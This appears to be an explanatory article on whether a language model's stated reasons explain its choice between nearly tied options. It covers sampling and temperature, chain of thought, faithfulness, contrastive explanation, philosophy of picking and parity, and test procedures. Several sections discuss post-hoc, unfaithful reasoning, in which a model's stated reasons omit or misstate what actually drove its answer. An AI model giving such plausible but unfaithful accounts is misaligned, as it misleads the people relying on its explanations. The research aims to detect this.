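# Whether a language model's stated reasoning explains its choice between nearly tied options

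## How a language model reaches a choice and states its reasons

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often have to choose between two options, and they usually give reasons for their choice. Suppose a small charity asks a model which of two applicants to hire as finance manager. Marsh has twelve years of accounting experience at large firms but has never worked for a charity. Doyle has four years of experience, all in charities, and knows how grant funding works. The model recommends Marsh and gives three reasons: the job is technical, errors in the accounts would be costly, and a capable accountant can learn the rules on grants within months.

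If the charity sends the same question again, the model may well name Doyle, with an equally good paragraph about knowing the sector from the inside. Each complete answer, including its reasoning, is a *run*. In a *close choice*, repeated runs of the same model on the same question split almost evenly between two options. Most readers would assume that the paragraph about technical skill explains why the model named Marsh the first time. Whether they are right depends partly on how the model produces the name and the paragraph.

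### From scores to a name

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a number called a *logit* for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means the token is more likely to come next. Logits can be negative and need not add up to one, so a function called the *softmax* converts them into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The software that runs the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities.

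*Temperature* is a setting that changes how even the draw is. The software divides every logit by the temperature, T, before it applies the softmax. If only the two names are in play, with logits a for Marsh and b for Doyle, the formula reduces to this:

P(Marsh) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)/T))

Only the gap between the logits matters, then, and not their size. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 0.1 gives Marsh 52.5% and Doyle 47.5%. A gap of 1.0 gives 73% against 27%. Other temperatures stretch or shrink the difference:

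| Logit gap in favour of Marsh | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55.0% | 52.5% | 51.2% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 88.1% | 73.1% | 62.2% | 100% |

In *greedy decoding*, shown in the last column, the software always takes the token with the highest logit, with no random draw. A temperature of exactly zero would mean dividing by zero, so many interfaces treat it as a request for greedy decoding. A charity that asked its question a hundred times under greedy decoding would get Marsh every time (rounding errors aside), whether the logit gap was 0.1 or 10. Unanimity at temperature zero therefore shows that Marsh had the higher logit, but not that the model strongly favours Marsh.

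Outside testers cannot always choose these settings. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers using Claude's reasoning features, lists more than a dozen recent models that accept only the default temperature. To learn how those models' answers split, a tester has to run the question many times at that temperature.

### The model's own words as input

The software draws the tokens of a paragraph one at a time. It adds each token to the text, and the model computes new logits for the next one. The model's input therefore includes everything it has already written.

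In *chain of thought*, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, either because the prompt asks it to think step by step or because its developers trained it to do so unprompted, as with the systems now sold as reasoning models. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Lanham, Chen and colleagues, separates the stages clearly. The model receives a multiple-choice question and writes its reasoning. A further prompt then asks for the single most likely answer given all of the above, and the researchers record the probability of each option at the next token. That probability depends on both the question and the reasoning the model has written.

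For the charity's question, this means that chance can affect the choice long before either name appears. Suppose the model begins by naming the most important consideration, and "technical" and "sector" have almost equal logits at that point. If the software draws "technical", the next sentence will probably also be about technical skill, and a hundred words later the text is a case for Marsh. On another run the software draws "sector", and the text becomes a case for Doyle. In neither run does the software draw between the two names at even odds, because the earlier text has already made one of them more likely.

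The model could also have written the same text if its internal computation already favoured Marsh before it produced any reasoning, and the reasoning followed that preference. Lanham and colleagues call reasoning *post-hoc* if a model produces it after the conclusion is already certain. They point out that sampling the reasoning before the answer does not make it a cause of the answer.

### Which text counts as the reasons

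So far "the reasoning" has meant whatever the model wrote before it answered. Users often see something else.

*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) distinguishes between two things that a provider may show. *Raw reasoning* is an "explicit, model-generated reasoning trace" that developers can access through software, and a *summary* is a rewording that the provider controls. The large commercial providers mostly offer summaries. Anthropic states that no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought, and its recent models hide even the summary unless the developer asks for it. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* and Google's *Gemini thinking* also describe offering a summary on request and withholding the raw tokens. Raw reasoning is available from several models with downloadable weights. The March 2026 survey in *When the Chain Breaks* lists DeepSeek-R1, Qwen and Mistral's Magistral, and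 OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* covers the company's own open model.

According to Anthropic, a different model writes the summary, and the model that does the reasoning never receives it. The summary therefore cannot have influenced the answer, though at best it describes a text that could have. Anthropic also states that summarization preserves the key ideas, which is probably enough for many purposes. In a close choice, though, the interesting part of the reasoning may be half a sentence in which the model drops the case for Doyle, and a reader who has only the summary cannot check whether the summary left that out.

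Summaries also rule out some tests. *Resampling*, which cuts the reasoning at some point and has the model continue from there many times, requires the original text and a model that will continue from it. Anthropic notes that Claude models from version 4.6 onwards reject requests that supply the beginning of the model's reply. Testers also can't easily avoid the summary by asking the model to write out its internal reasoning in the reply, since several recent Claude models may refuse. Much of the detailed research on reasoning therefore has to use open models, and its findings may not apply to commercial ones.

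Then there are the reasons that come after the answer. A reply that opens with "I would hire Marsh" and goes on to explain has already committed itself to the name before the first reason appears. Those reasons may repeat earlier reasoning that the user never saw, or they may be new. The same doubt applies to a *later explanation*, which the user requests in a follow-up message. What the model has to go on at that point depends on the product:

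- OpenAI's guide, written for models such as GPT-5.5, shows a conversation in which the questions and answers carry over from one step to the next while the reasoning tokens drop out.
- Anthropic's newer models keep earlier reasoning in view by default, as long as the developer's software sends it back in encrypted form. Older Claude models discard it once the user sends a new message.
- Google's interface treats each request independently and uses encrypted "thought signatures" to carry the reasoning forward.

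When the model no longer has access to its earlier reasoning, it explains its choice of Marsh using only the question and the answer, which any outsider would also have.

### Two places where a choice can be close

When a model reasons before it answers, there are two ways to measure how close two options are, and they can disagree completely. One is to ask the question a hundred times and count how often the model picks each name. The other is to stop a single run just before the model writes the name and compare the probabilities of Marsh and Doyle, given all the text up to that point.

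One formula connects them. Write r for a piece of reasoning:

P(Marsh | question) = Σ P(r | question) × P(Marsh | question, r)

The vertical bar means "given", and the sum runs over every r that the model might write. The left side is the share of whole runs that end in "Marsh". The last term on the right is the probability of "Marsh" at the answer token after one argument r. Nobody can list every possible r, so *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) approximates the sum with a small set of alternatives. A simpler way to estimate it is to repeat the question, since each run draws one r.

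A model's overall split between two options can differ widely from the probabilities it gives them after writing its reasoning in a single run. Suppose the model argues for Marsh in 52 of 100 runs and for Doyle in the other 48, and that after each argument the answer token has a 99% chance of being the name argued for. Marsh's overall share is 0.52 × 0.99 + 0.48 × 0.01, or just under 52%. Suppose instead that in every run the model writes a comparison that favors neither, and the answer token then has a 52% chance of being Marsh and a 48% chance of being Doyle. The charity would see almost the same split in both cases.

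If the runs argue for opposite candidates, something tipped the choice during or before the reasoning, and the text may include it. But if every run's reasoning ends undecided, the random draw of the last token determined the choice, so the reasoning can't explain it.

When a model reasons its way to a conclusion before it answers, the pattern with confident, opposed arguments seems more likely than the other. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) describe a mechanism they call *implicit answer conditioning*, in which the reasoning converges on a conclusion before the model states it, making the answer token highly predictable. The token's probability then reflects agreement with the preceding text more than uncertainty about the question. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence on average in their data, so length alone does not explain the effect. They studied models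 that take images as well as text, so the idea may not apply equally to other models, but *TERMINATOR* (2026) describes a similar jump in token confidence where the final answer first appears in a chain of thought.

A near-certain answer token, then, is compatible with a perfectly close choice. A second run might argue for Doyle and end just as certain.

Averaging token probabilities over many runs still doesn't show how the answers split. Welch and colleagues warn that some measures combine these probabilities but treat each run separately, so they can give a low uncertainty score even when the answers differ. In the invented example, each of the hundred answer tokens has a probability of 99%, so the average is also 99%, although the answers split almost evenly. The split does show in *consistency*, their term for the share of runs that agree with the majority answer. Here it is 52 in 100,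 barely above the minimum for two options. The closeness score, defined in a later section, starts from the same kind of count.

Papers that describe a model as "confident" do not always make clear which kind of uncertainty they measured. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) distinguishes two common measures, semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty across sampled answers, and token confidence, which uses the probabilities within a single reasoning chain.

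Researchers can also follow a single run from the undecided state to the decided one. *Learning When to Sample* (2026) describes a procedure that splits the reasoning into sentences and, after each one, computes how probable the model would find each answer option if it had to answer at that point. The calculation adjusts for length, because a long option would otherwise look improbable just for containing more tokens. The resulting probabilities apply only to that run. For the charity's question, the probability of Marsh might be 52% after the first sentence, 58% after the second and 97% after the third, which would suggest that the choice stopped being close at the third sentence.

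### Faithful reasons and plausible reasons

Researchers often describe an explanation by its *plausibility* and its *faithfulness*, and it can have either without the other. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process.

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) offers a definition of faithfulness that is easier to apply to a particular paragraph. It compares the factors that an explanation implies were influential with the factors that actually were. Suppose the paragraph about Marsh mentions technical skill and the cost of errors, but the model's choice depended on technical skill and on Marsh's application coming first in the prompt. The paragraph then includes a factor that had no effect and omits one that did, though it reads as well as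 an accurate explanation would.

Plausibility is an unusually poor guide to faithfulness when the options are nearly equal, because good reasons exist on both sides and a fluent writer can make a convincing case for either applicant. The faithful explanation may convince nobody. For example, the model could have named Marsh because that application came first, though the charity would find that explanation absurd.

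Training probably also favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that it does, and that most evaluations of models' explanations of themselves concentrate on plausibility too. People can tell from reading an explanation whether it is convincing, but not whether it matches what happened inside the model.

Researchers also cannot check a model's stated reasoning against a known right answer. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that they assess faithfulness through proxies, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. These proxies rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *FAITHCOT-BENCH* that most studies establish that chains of thought can be unfaithful in general, whereas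 a user wants to know whether one particular piece of reasoning is faithful. The charity is in this position with its single paragraph about Marsh.

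## What an explanation of a close choice has to explain

A charity that asks why the model recommended Marsh may want to know what Marsh had to offer, why the model favours Marsh (to whatever degree it does) when asked the same question repeatedly, or why it recommended Marsh rather than Doyle in this particular answer. The paragraph about technical skill could answer the first question well, the second badly and the third not at all. Calling the reasons an explanation of "the choice" therefore means little without specifying which question they are meant to answer.

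Each question sets a standard for the stated reasons, and the standards get harder to meet:

- *Contention*: the reasons show why the option was a serious candidate. If they do, the option's share of runs should fall when they are absent.
- *Leaning*: the reasons show why the model picks this option more often than its rival when it gets this prompt.
- *Contrast*: the reasons show why this run ended with this option and not the other one.

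Contention and leaning concern what the model does over many runs. Contrast concerns a single run, which is usually all that a user has.

### Safety against cost

Suppose the charity also needs a minibus and asks the model to recommend either minibus A, which is safer, or minibus B, which is cheaper. Using invented numbers, A's safety advantage adds 0.9 to its score, and B's lower price adds 0.8 to B's score. The difference, 0.1, is the logit for A. Earlier, a logit was a score for a single token, but here it describes the whole run, including the reasoning. The same formula converts it into the share of runs that recommend A: 1 / (1 + e^(−0.1)) = 52.5%.

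The prompt has to list one of the minibuses first. Suppose that being listed first adds 0.4 in an option's favor. Real models also show this kind of bias.

| Safety advantage of A | Order | Logit for A | Runs that choose A | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | no effect | 0.1 | 52.5% | A, barely |
| 0.9 | A first | 0.5 | 62.2% | A |
| 0.9 | B first | −0.3 | 42.6% | B |
| 1.8 | no effect | 1.0 | 73.1% | A |
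| 1.8 | A first | 1.4 | 80.2% | A |
| 1.8 | B first | 0.6 | 64.6% | A |

Safety meets the contention standard throughout. Without a safety advantage, and ignoring order, A would have a logit of −0.8 and a share of 31%. Price meets the same standard for B.

Whether safety and cost explain the model's leaning depends on the size of the safety advantage. When the advantage is 0.9 and B comes first, the model picks B in 57% of runs, although safety and cost together favour A, so those reasons can't explain the leaning. When A comes first, the model leans towards A, but the reasons supply only 0.1 of the total 0.5 in A's favour, and order supplies the rest. When the safety advantage is 1.8, the reasons contribute 1.0 and order can add or subtract only 0.4, so the model usually picks A in either order and the reasons meet the standard. The dividing line is a safety advantage of 1.2, at which the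 model picks A and B equally often when B comes first.

The reasons fail the contrast standard in every row of the table. Even when the model chooses A in 80% of runs, it chooses B in the rest, although A's safety and B's price are the same in every run.

It also helps to ask how often order is the tipping factor, meaning whatever made the model give this answer and not its rival. Imagine that each run draws a number between 0 and 100 and picks A if the number is below A's share. With a safety advantage of 0.9, a number below 42.6 produces A in either order, and a number above 62.2 produces B in either order. Only the numbers in between, about 20 in every 100, give a different answer when the order changes. Order therefore reverses the usual answer while making no difference to four runs out of five. (A real run involves hundreds of draws, so this is a simplification.)

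### Why A rather than B

It may seem unfair to ask so much of a reason, because people often explain events without showing that nothing else could have happened. The philosopher David Lewis defends this practice in *Causal Explanation*, where he holds that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. If a car crash has an icy road, a bald tyre and a drunk driver in its history, someone who mentions only the tyre has explained something.

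Explaining why one thing happened rather than another takes less of the event's history than explaining why it happened at all, but the explanation has to cite something that would not have been part of the alternative's history. Lewis's example is his own visit to Melbourne in 1979. He went there rather than to Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington because Monash University invited him. He also likes going to places with good friends and good philosophy, and that was among the causes of the trip. But it would equally have been among the causes of a trip to Oxford, so it doesn't explain why he went to Melbourne instead.

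Safety passes that test because it was a cause of the model's choosing A and would not have been a cause of its choosing B. But the test seems too easy to pass, as Lipton shows in *Making a Difference*. Suppose that Monash and Oxford had both invited Lewis. The Monash invitation would still have been a cause of his going to Monash and would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford, yet it doesn't explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. In a close choice, each option likewise has something in its favor, here A's safety and B's price.

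Lipton finds that Lewis's account rules out too much if we try to rescue it by treating all invitations as the same type of cause. If Lewis only ever goes where he is invited, an invitation would also have been a cause of his going to Oxford, so the Monash invitation would fail to explain his trip even when it was the only one he received.

Lipton proposes a difference model instead. On this model, we explain why A happened rather than B by citing a cause of A that had no counterpart in the case of B. An invitation from Monash explains a trip there rather than to Oxford only if Oxford sent none. Lipton admits that the model is too simple as it stands. He leaves open one question that arises in every close choice, which is how to handle several differences that favor different options. The minibuses, for example, differ in safety, price and position. A sensible extension would be to measure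 how much of A's advantage remains after weighing it against B's. A good deal remains when the safety advantage is 1.8, but almost nothing remains when it is 0.9.

Lipton also compares contrastive explanation with John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which investigators look for a cause by comparing a case where the effect occurs with a similar case where it doesn't. He writes that the ideal would be to compare a case with itself, as it would have been had the effect not occurred. Nobody can do that with a person, so investigators look for a closely similar case. A language model allows a much closer comparison, because a tester can send the same prompt to the same model twice. If one run ends with A and the other with B, the prompt can't explain the difference because both runs share it, which leaves the text that the model wrote along the way.

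The right explanation therefore depends on which runs are compared. If the charity compares a batch of runs that had A first with a batch that had B first, the order explains the difference. If it compares two runs on the same prompt, the order is the same in both, so the difference must have another explanation, which may be chance.

### Reasons and chance

According to Lewis, we can answer "why A?" about a chance event by describing its causes. But "why A rather than B?" has no positive answer, because the history that led to A would have been exactly the same if the outcome had been B. He adds that this holds whatever the probabilities are, so on his view the reasons fail the contrast standard at 80% just as they do at 52.5%.

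This needs some adjustment for language models, because software usually generates its random numbers by a fixed procedure from a starting value, so the histories of two runs differ in the numbers drawn. Anyone who had recorded those numbers could cite them to explain why the run ended with A, but they are not a reason for buying a minibus.

A later difference between the runs is more useful. As with "technical" and "sector" in the hiring question, an early draw can start one run on safety and another on the budget. Unless the reasoning is post-hoc, the opening sentence about safety, which appears in only one run, can explain why that run ended with A rather than B. The reasoning can therefore meet the contrast standard from that sentence onwards, but only the draw explains why the model wrote the sentence itself.

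Philosophers of free will have argued over the human version of this problem. Robert Kane holds that some free choices are undetermined. He argues that a person torn between two actions has reasons for each, so whichever she chooses, she acts for her own reasons. Critics reply that this leaves the choice to luck. If two people were alike in every thought and motive up to the moment of decision, and one then did A while the other did B, nothing about either of them would explain the difference.

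Kane's best defense is that the person who does A still acts on purpose, for reasons she accepts. That seems right, but it doesn't answer the contrastive question of why she did A rather than B. Randolph Clarke argues that some accounts of contrastive explanation do leave room for undetermined choices. Lipton's is plausibly one of them, since it requires a cause of A that has no counterpart for B but doesn't require that the cause guarantee the result. If the reasons for A were much stronger than the reasons for B, that would be a real difference between the options. Critics can answer that the person would have had the same stronger reasons for A even if she had done B.

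Probabilistic explanations may solve this problem. Khalifa, who defends contrastive explanation, cites Christopher Hitchcock's 1999 work as applying it to probabilistic cases. One could say that a factor helps explain why the model chose A rather than B if it raises the odds of A against B. With a safety advantage of 1.8, safety and cost together multiply the odds of A by e^1.0, or about 2.7. With an advantage of 0.9, they multiply the odds by only 1.1, while listing A first multiplies them by 1.5. By this measure, the order explains the close choice better than safety and cost together do.

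Information about odds is useful, but the leaning standard already covers it. It seems clearer to keep the contrast standard strict, as Lewis does, and accept that stated reasons will often fail it. This dispute matters little for close choices, because even the more generous view requires one set of reasons to be noticeably stronger.

### Picking and choosing

A model can fail the contrast standard without being at fault. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser's 1977 paper "Picking and Choosing" distinguished two ways of taking one option from several. By their definition, which Sunstein quotes in *Picking vs. Choosing*, people choose among several options when taking one is "determined by the differences in one's preferences over them", and they pick when they have no such preferences.

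Ullmann-Margalit, in *Opting*, gives the example of a bowl of sweets that all look the same. You may take only one, and you would rather have one than none. You have a good reason to take a sweet, but no reason to take one rather than another. Leibniz concluded that no choice is possible in such a case, because a choice must have a reason. Ullmann-Margalit accepts that rational choice is impossible here, but people still pick a sweet. Stone, in *The Concept of Picking*, regards picking as no less desirable than choosing in the right circumstances, but thinks the two need different kinds of justification. Picking is justified because the reasons have failed to single out an option, and a process unrelated to reasons then has to settle the matter.

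Picking does not require identical objects, so a choice between the two minibuses can still be picking even though they, unlike the sweets, differ. Pettigrew, in *Normal Rationality*, a review of Ullmann-Margalit's collected essays, explains that the symmetry is in the reasons. It can arise because the known differences don't matter or because the person doesn't know what the differences are. Ullmann-Margalit also points out that picking doesn't have to be trivial.

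People who often have to pick without a preference tend to adopt a rule, such as always taking the left-hand can of soup from the shelf. Pettigrew notes that an observer would be wrong to infer from this habit that the shopper preferred left-hand cans. Similarly, if a model named the first option every time, its answers would be consistent, but an observer couldn't learn from them how it weighs safety against cost.

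There are good reasons for some tie-breaking rules. Pettigrew's example is the presumption of innocence, which settles what a court should do when the evidence is balanced. A model could also use such a rule. If it writes "these two are very close, so I will go with the safer one", and it really follows that rule, the rule explains why it recommended A rather than B. But a model that followed the rule reliably would recommend A nearly every time. If its runs split evenly between A and B, either it isn't following the rule or it follows the rule only on some runs, in which case something else has to explain which ones.

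People who can't decide between two options may still lean toward one. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. One group of 60 had to name a patient in each of 15 cases, while another group of 62 could also answer "flip a coin". The more popular patient in each pair received 83% of the votes in the first group, but only 77% in the second when each coin flip was counted as half a vote for each patient. These figures should match if people ask for a coin only when they have no preference. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin-flip answers would have gone to the more popular patient had a decision been forced.

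The researchers describe three sources of indecision. The options may be too similar, they may both be bad or both be very attractive, or each may be better than the other in some respect. The third fits Marsh and Doyle much better than the bowl of sweets does.

### Options that differ without either being better

Some philosophers think that options like these are not equally good. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Each surpasses the other in some respects, and neither is obviously more creative overall. She makes the same point about careers in accounting and skydiving.

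The main argument that such options are not equal is the *small-improvement argument*, which *Parity of Value* (2007) sets out. Mozart is neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo. Now imagine Mozart+, who is slightly more creative than Mozart. If Mozart and Michelangelo were equally creative, Mozart+ would have to be more creative than Michelangelo, but he does not seem to be. So Mozart and Michelangelo are not equally creative, even though neither is more creative than the other.

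The charity could go through the same steps with its applicants. If Marsh had thirteen years of accounting experience instead of twelve, Marsh would be a stronger candidate, but that would hardly settle the choice between Marsh and Doyle. If the two had been exactly equal before, the extra year should have settled it.

Joseph Raz, who discussed such cases in 1986, took them as a sign that the options are incomparable. This is the simplest conclusion if none of the three ordinary comparisons holds. Chang disagrees and proposes a fourth relation, which she calls *parity*. Her argument compares Mozart with a series of artists. The first is so bad that Mozart is clearly better, and each of the others is slightly better than the one before, until one is in Michelangelo's class. She thinks no small improvement could make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable.

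This resembles the old puzzle in which removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, so a single grain is a heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, asks whether Chang's argument is a puzzle of the same kind. *Parity and Comparability* also raises a concern about this stage of her case. Others doubt the starting point and suggest that one option is better, or that the two are equal, and that people can't tell. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, calls this a minority position and rejects it because the choice can stay hard even with full information. Jean-Paul Sartre's student, torn between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, might have known exactly what each course would achieve and still found neither better.

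For explaining a choice, Raz's and Chang's views have more in common than their dispute suggests. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) describes hard cases in which each option has reasons in its favour, but those reasons run out when compared with the reasons for the others. The reasons then meet only the contention standard. They make both applicants worth hiring but don't rank one above the other.

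Chang's *Three Dogmas of Normativity* sets an "activist" view of rational agency against the usual "passivist" one. Wang agrees with her that people can often resolve a hard choice by deliberating, forming a new preference without learning anything new. He doubts that AI agents can do this, arguing that they can pick but lack the autonomy to change their own objectives. A defender of the models could reply that something similar happens within a run, since the model writes that safety matters most and its later text follows from that. But a person who had settled such a question would normally remember the answer, and if the model's next run emphasizes cost just as strongly, it is hard to see what the first run resolved.

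The minibus example leaves all of this out, because it reduces every consideration to one number. Wang points out that a single weighted score assumes that any two options can be ranked or are equal. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, make the related point that the standard statistical models of choice, which treat each answer as a difference between scores plus noise, can't distinguish conflict from indifference. A person might choose almost at random between saving their mother and saving a thousand strangers because they are conflicted, or between saving an old sandwich and saving a plastic bag because they are indifferent.

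The model chooses A in 52.5% of runs when A has a safety advantage of 9.0 and B has a price advantage of 8.9. It chooses A equally often when A has a safety advantage of 0.1 and B has no price advantage. Removing safety lowers A's share to about one run in 7,000 in the first case but only to 50% in the second. A nearly even split can therefore occur when there are very strong reasons on both sides, and the contention standard is the one that detects them.

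The small-improvement argument also suggests a test of whether a single score is adequate. If one score and a constant amount of noise produce every choice, the logits should add up. Suppose the model picks the improved Marsh over the original Marsh in 99% of runs, a logit of about 4.6, and the original Marsh over Doyle in 52.5%. It should then pick the improved Marsh over Doyle in just over 99% of runs. If it does so in only 55%, no single score with constant noise fits its choices. That would be a reason to distrust any explanation of the form "Marsh scored slightly higher", but it would not prove that the applicants are incommensurable. Two nearly identical CVs are easier to compare, so the model may be less erratic with them.

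### Incomplete reasons and false ones

A model's stated reasons can be true even when the reasons for each option were balanced. If the model writes that it recommends A because A is safer, and the safety advantage did raise A's share from 31% to 52.5%, its statement is true but incomplete, because it omits the price, the order of the options and the randomness of sampling.

Lewis lists these faults separately among the ways an explanation can be unsatisfactory. The information may be false. It may be true but slight. The explainer may have had no good reason to believe it, even if it is true, which is a particular worry when a model explains an earlier answer that it can no longer trace. Or it may be true and substantial but concern a part of the history that the listener didn't ask about. Balanced reasons give grounds for suspecting that an explanation is slight or addresses the wrong part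 of the history, but not that it is false.

Whether the stated reasons are false depends on exactly what the model writes. Take the close version of the minibus choice, with a safety advantage of 0.9:

| What the model writes | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "A is safer, which counts in its favour." | True |
| "A's safety slightly outweighs B's lower price." | True, by 0.1 |
| "I would usually recommend A, whichever came first." | False: with B first, the usual answer is B |
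| "B's lower price outweighs A's safety." | False, although the model may well write it on a run that ends with B |

With a safety advantage of 1.8, the third sentence becomes true, though the paragraph would read the same to the charity. "Safety made the answer certain" would be false in both versions. A tester therefore has to check each claim separately, and in a close choice the claims most likely to be false are those about how much a reason mattered. A model that writes only "A is safer" makes a modest claim that can hardly be wrong, but if it writes that safety was decisive, it claims to meet the contrast standard, and another run on the same prompt may show that it didn't.

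## How to establish that two options are nearly tied

One answer can't show whether a choice was close. A charity that receives a single paragraph about technical skill can't tell whether the model would recommend Marsh in 52% of runs or in all of them. To find out, a tester has to ask the question many times and vary the details of the prompt that shouldn't matter.

### Counting the answers

A reasonable procedure has five steps:

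1. Fix the model version, temperature, reasoning setting and wording, and start a new conversation for every run.
2. Write four versions of the prompt. Marsh comes first in two of them and Doyle in the other two, and each applicant carries each label (say, "Candidate J" and "Candidate F") once in each position.
3. Run every version equally often, and count refusals and unclear answers separately.
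4. For each version, and for all of them together, compute p, the share of clear answers that name Marsh, and the closeness score, u = 1 − |2p − 1|.
5. Report a range of uncertainty for p alongside the score.

The closeness score is twice the share of the less common answer. It is 0.96 if the model answers Marsh in 52 of 100 runs, 0.40 if it does so in 80, and 0 if it does so in all 100.

Labels can matter as much as order. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, used twelve versions of each prompt, with three pairs of letters as labels. When the open model Nemotron 3.5 Lightning answered without reasoning, it chose an action 48 percentage points more often when the action was labeled Z than when it was labeled W.

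Foster's main experiment also shows why each version of a prompt needs its own score. In *matching pennies*, two players simultaneously choose one of two actions. One player earns more if the actions match, and the other if they differ. In the symmetric version of the game, neither action is better. Six models played the matching side, with reasoning, and nearly always chose whichever action came first in the prompt. The three commercial models did so in at least 348 of 360 runs each, and the three open models in at least 1,432 of 1,440. Because Foster put each action first equally often, each was chosen about half the time overall. The overall closeness score would therefore be near 1, even though the models nearly always chose the same action on any single version of the prompt.

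Both scores are useful. The score for one version predicts what the charity would see if it sent its own prompt again, while the overall score is better evidence of how the model compares the applicants.

### How many runs are enough

Unanimity in a small sample proves surprisingly little. Suppose the model names Marsh in 21 runs out of 21. If it would name Doyle 13.3% of the time in the long run, the chance of getting 21 Marshes in a row would still be 0.867^21, or 5%. At the usual one-sided 95% confidence level, then, the tester can rule out only minority shares above about 13%. For n unanimous runs the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n):

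| Unanimous runs | Minority share could be as high as | Closeness score could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 0.90 |
| 10 | 26% | 0.52 |
| 21 | 13% | 0.27 |
| 59 | 5% | 0.10 |
| 299 | 1% | 0.02 |

Someone who asks five times and gets the same name each time may still be looking at a close choice.

With n runs, the 95% margin of error for a share near one half is about 98/√n percentage points. If 52 runs in 100 name Marsh, the true share could be from 42% to 62%. If 208 in 400 do, the range narrows to between 47% and 57%. More runs would narrow it further but could never prove an exact tie, so a tester might decide in advance to call a choice close only if the whole range lies between 40% and 60%, which corresponds to a closeness score of at least 0.8. Of the two results above, only the one from 400 runs would qualify.

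Small samples also make ties look less close than they are. Twenty runs of a perfect tie usually won't split ten and ten, and an imbalance in either direction lowers the score, so the average score is only about 0.82. It is safer to calculate the range for p first and then convert that range to a score.

If the number of runs is limited, it makes sense to use more of them on some questions than on others. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) recommends a broad first round of questions, then a second round focused on those where the model is near indifference, because each extra answer is most informative there. The closeness score should come from the second round alone, since some questions will have looked close in the first round by luck.

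### Reading the probabilities instead

Economists often describe human choices with a *random utility model*, in which the chooser adds a random shock to the fixed value of each option and takes the higher total. Buchanan and Foster show that this description is exact when a language model answers with a single token. The logit is the fixed value, and the temperature multiplies the shock, which follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. Researchers have to infer a person's values from many choices, but they can read an open model's logits after running it once.

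For two options, this gives a direct formula for the closeness score:

u = 2 / (1 + e^(|gap|/T))

Here the gap is the difference between the two logits, and T is the temperature. With a gap of 1.0, the closeness score rises from 0.24 at T = 0.5 to 0.76 at T = 2. The score therefore means little unless the temperature is reported with it, while the gap does not depend on temperature.

Reading the gap is also much more precise than sampling. With a gap of 7, the model picks the weaker option about once in 1,100 answers, so that option would probably never appear in the samples.

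Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between two investment portfolios, each with a stated expected return and risk, and to reply with one letter. They read the logits of seven open models. For most of the commercial models, they repeated each question 20 to 50 times.

They also offered the models two identical portfolios. They measured even-handedness with a formula that matches the closeness score when the model puts all its probability on the two letters. The result should have been 1, but it averaged 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.001 for Qwen3 14B and 0.000 for Gemma 4. So a lopsided split in one version of a prompt is not evidence that the model prefers anything about the option itself.

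The habit mattered less when the options were less evenly matched. Among the seven open models, the slot never determined the answer when one portfolio had a higher return and lower risk. It determined the answer in 14% of comparisons when the higher return came with higher risk, and in 42% when the two portfolios were tied according to the model's estimated preferences.

To remove this effect, Buchanan and Foster ask each question in both orders and combine the logits. In the earlier minibus example, the logit for A was 0.5 when A came first and −0.3 when B did. The average, 0.1, is the difference in merit, and half the gap between the two logits, 0.4, is the effect of order.

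Averaging the shares instead can be badly misleading. Suppose A has a merit advantage of 1.0 logits and coming first adds 4.0 logits. The model picks A in 99.3% of runs when A comes first and in 4.7% when B does. The average of 52% looks like a near tie, but A's share would be 73% without the order effect. Sampling often can't correct this, because the logit has no finite estimate when every answer to one version is the same.

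The main problem with reading probabilities is that a model that reasons first has usually settled on an answer before it reaches the answer token. Reading them with reasoning turned off doesn't solve this, because reasoning can change the model's slot bias. When Buchanan and Foster let four models reason, the estimated slot bias of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.17 to 2.63, and that of Qwen3 8B reversed from 0.30 to −1.14. Some models also put probability on tokens that are not among the options. Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability there, which a tester who compared only the two option letters would miss.

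For an open model that reasons, combining the two methods is probably best. The tester samples a hundred pieces of reasoning, reads the probability of "Marsh" at the end of each, and averages the results. This estimates the same p as counting names, but without the noise from sampling the final name. It helps most when the reasoning ends undecided, and little when every run ends near certainty. With most commercial models, sampling is the only option, and as Foster notes, the providers don't disclose all the settings that govern it.

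### Why the answers split evenly

An even split can come from indifference, from a conflict between strong reasons, from missing information or from a habit of choosing by position. These call for different explanations, and changing the prompt can help to separate them:

| Source of the split | Swap the order | Improve Marsh slightly | Add relevant facts about the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Little change | Marsh wins nearly every run | Little change |
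| Conflict between reasons | Little change | Small shift towards Marsh | Split remains |
| Missing information | Little change | Small shift towards Marsh | Split disappears |
| Order habit | Usual answer reverses | No change until the improvement outweighs the habit | No change unless the facts outweigh the habit |

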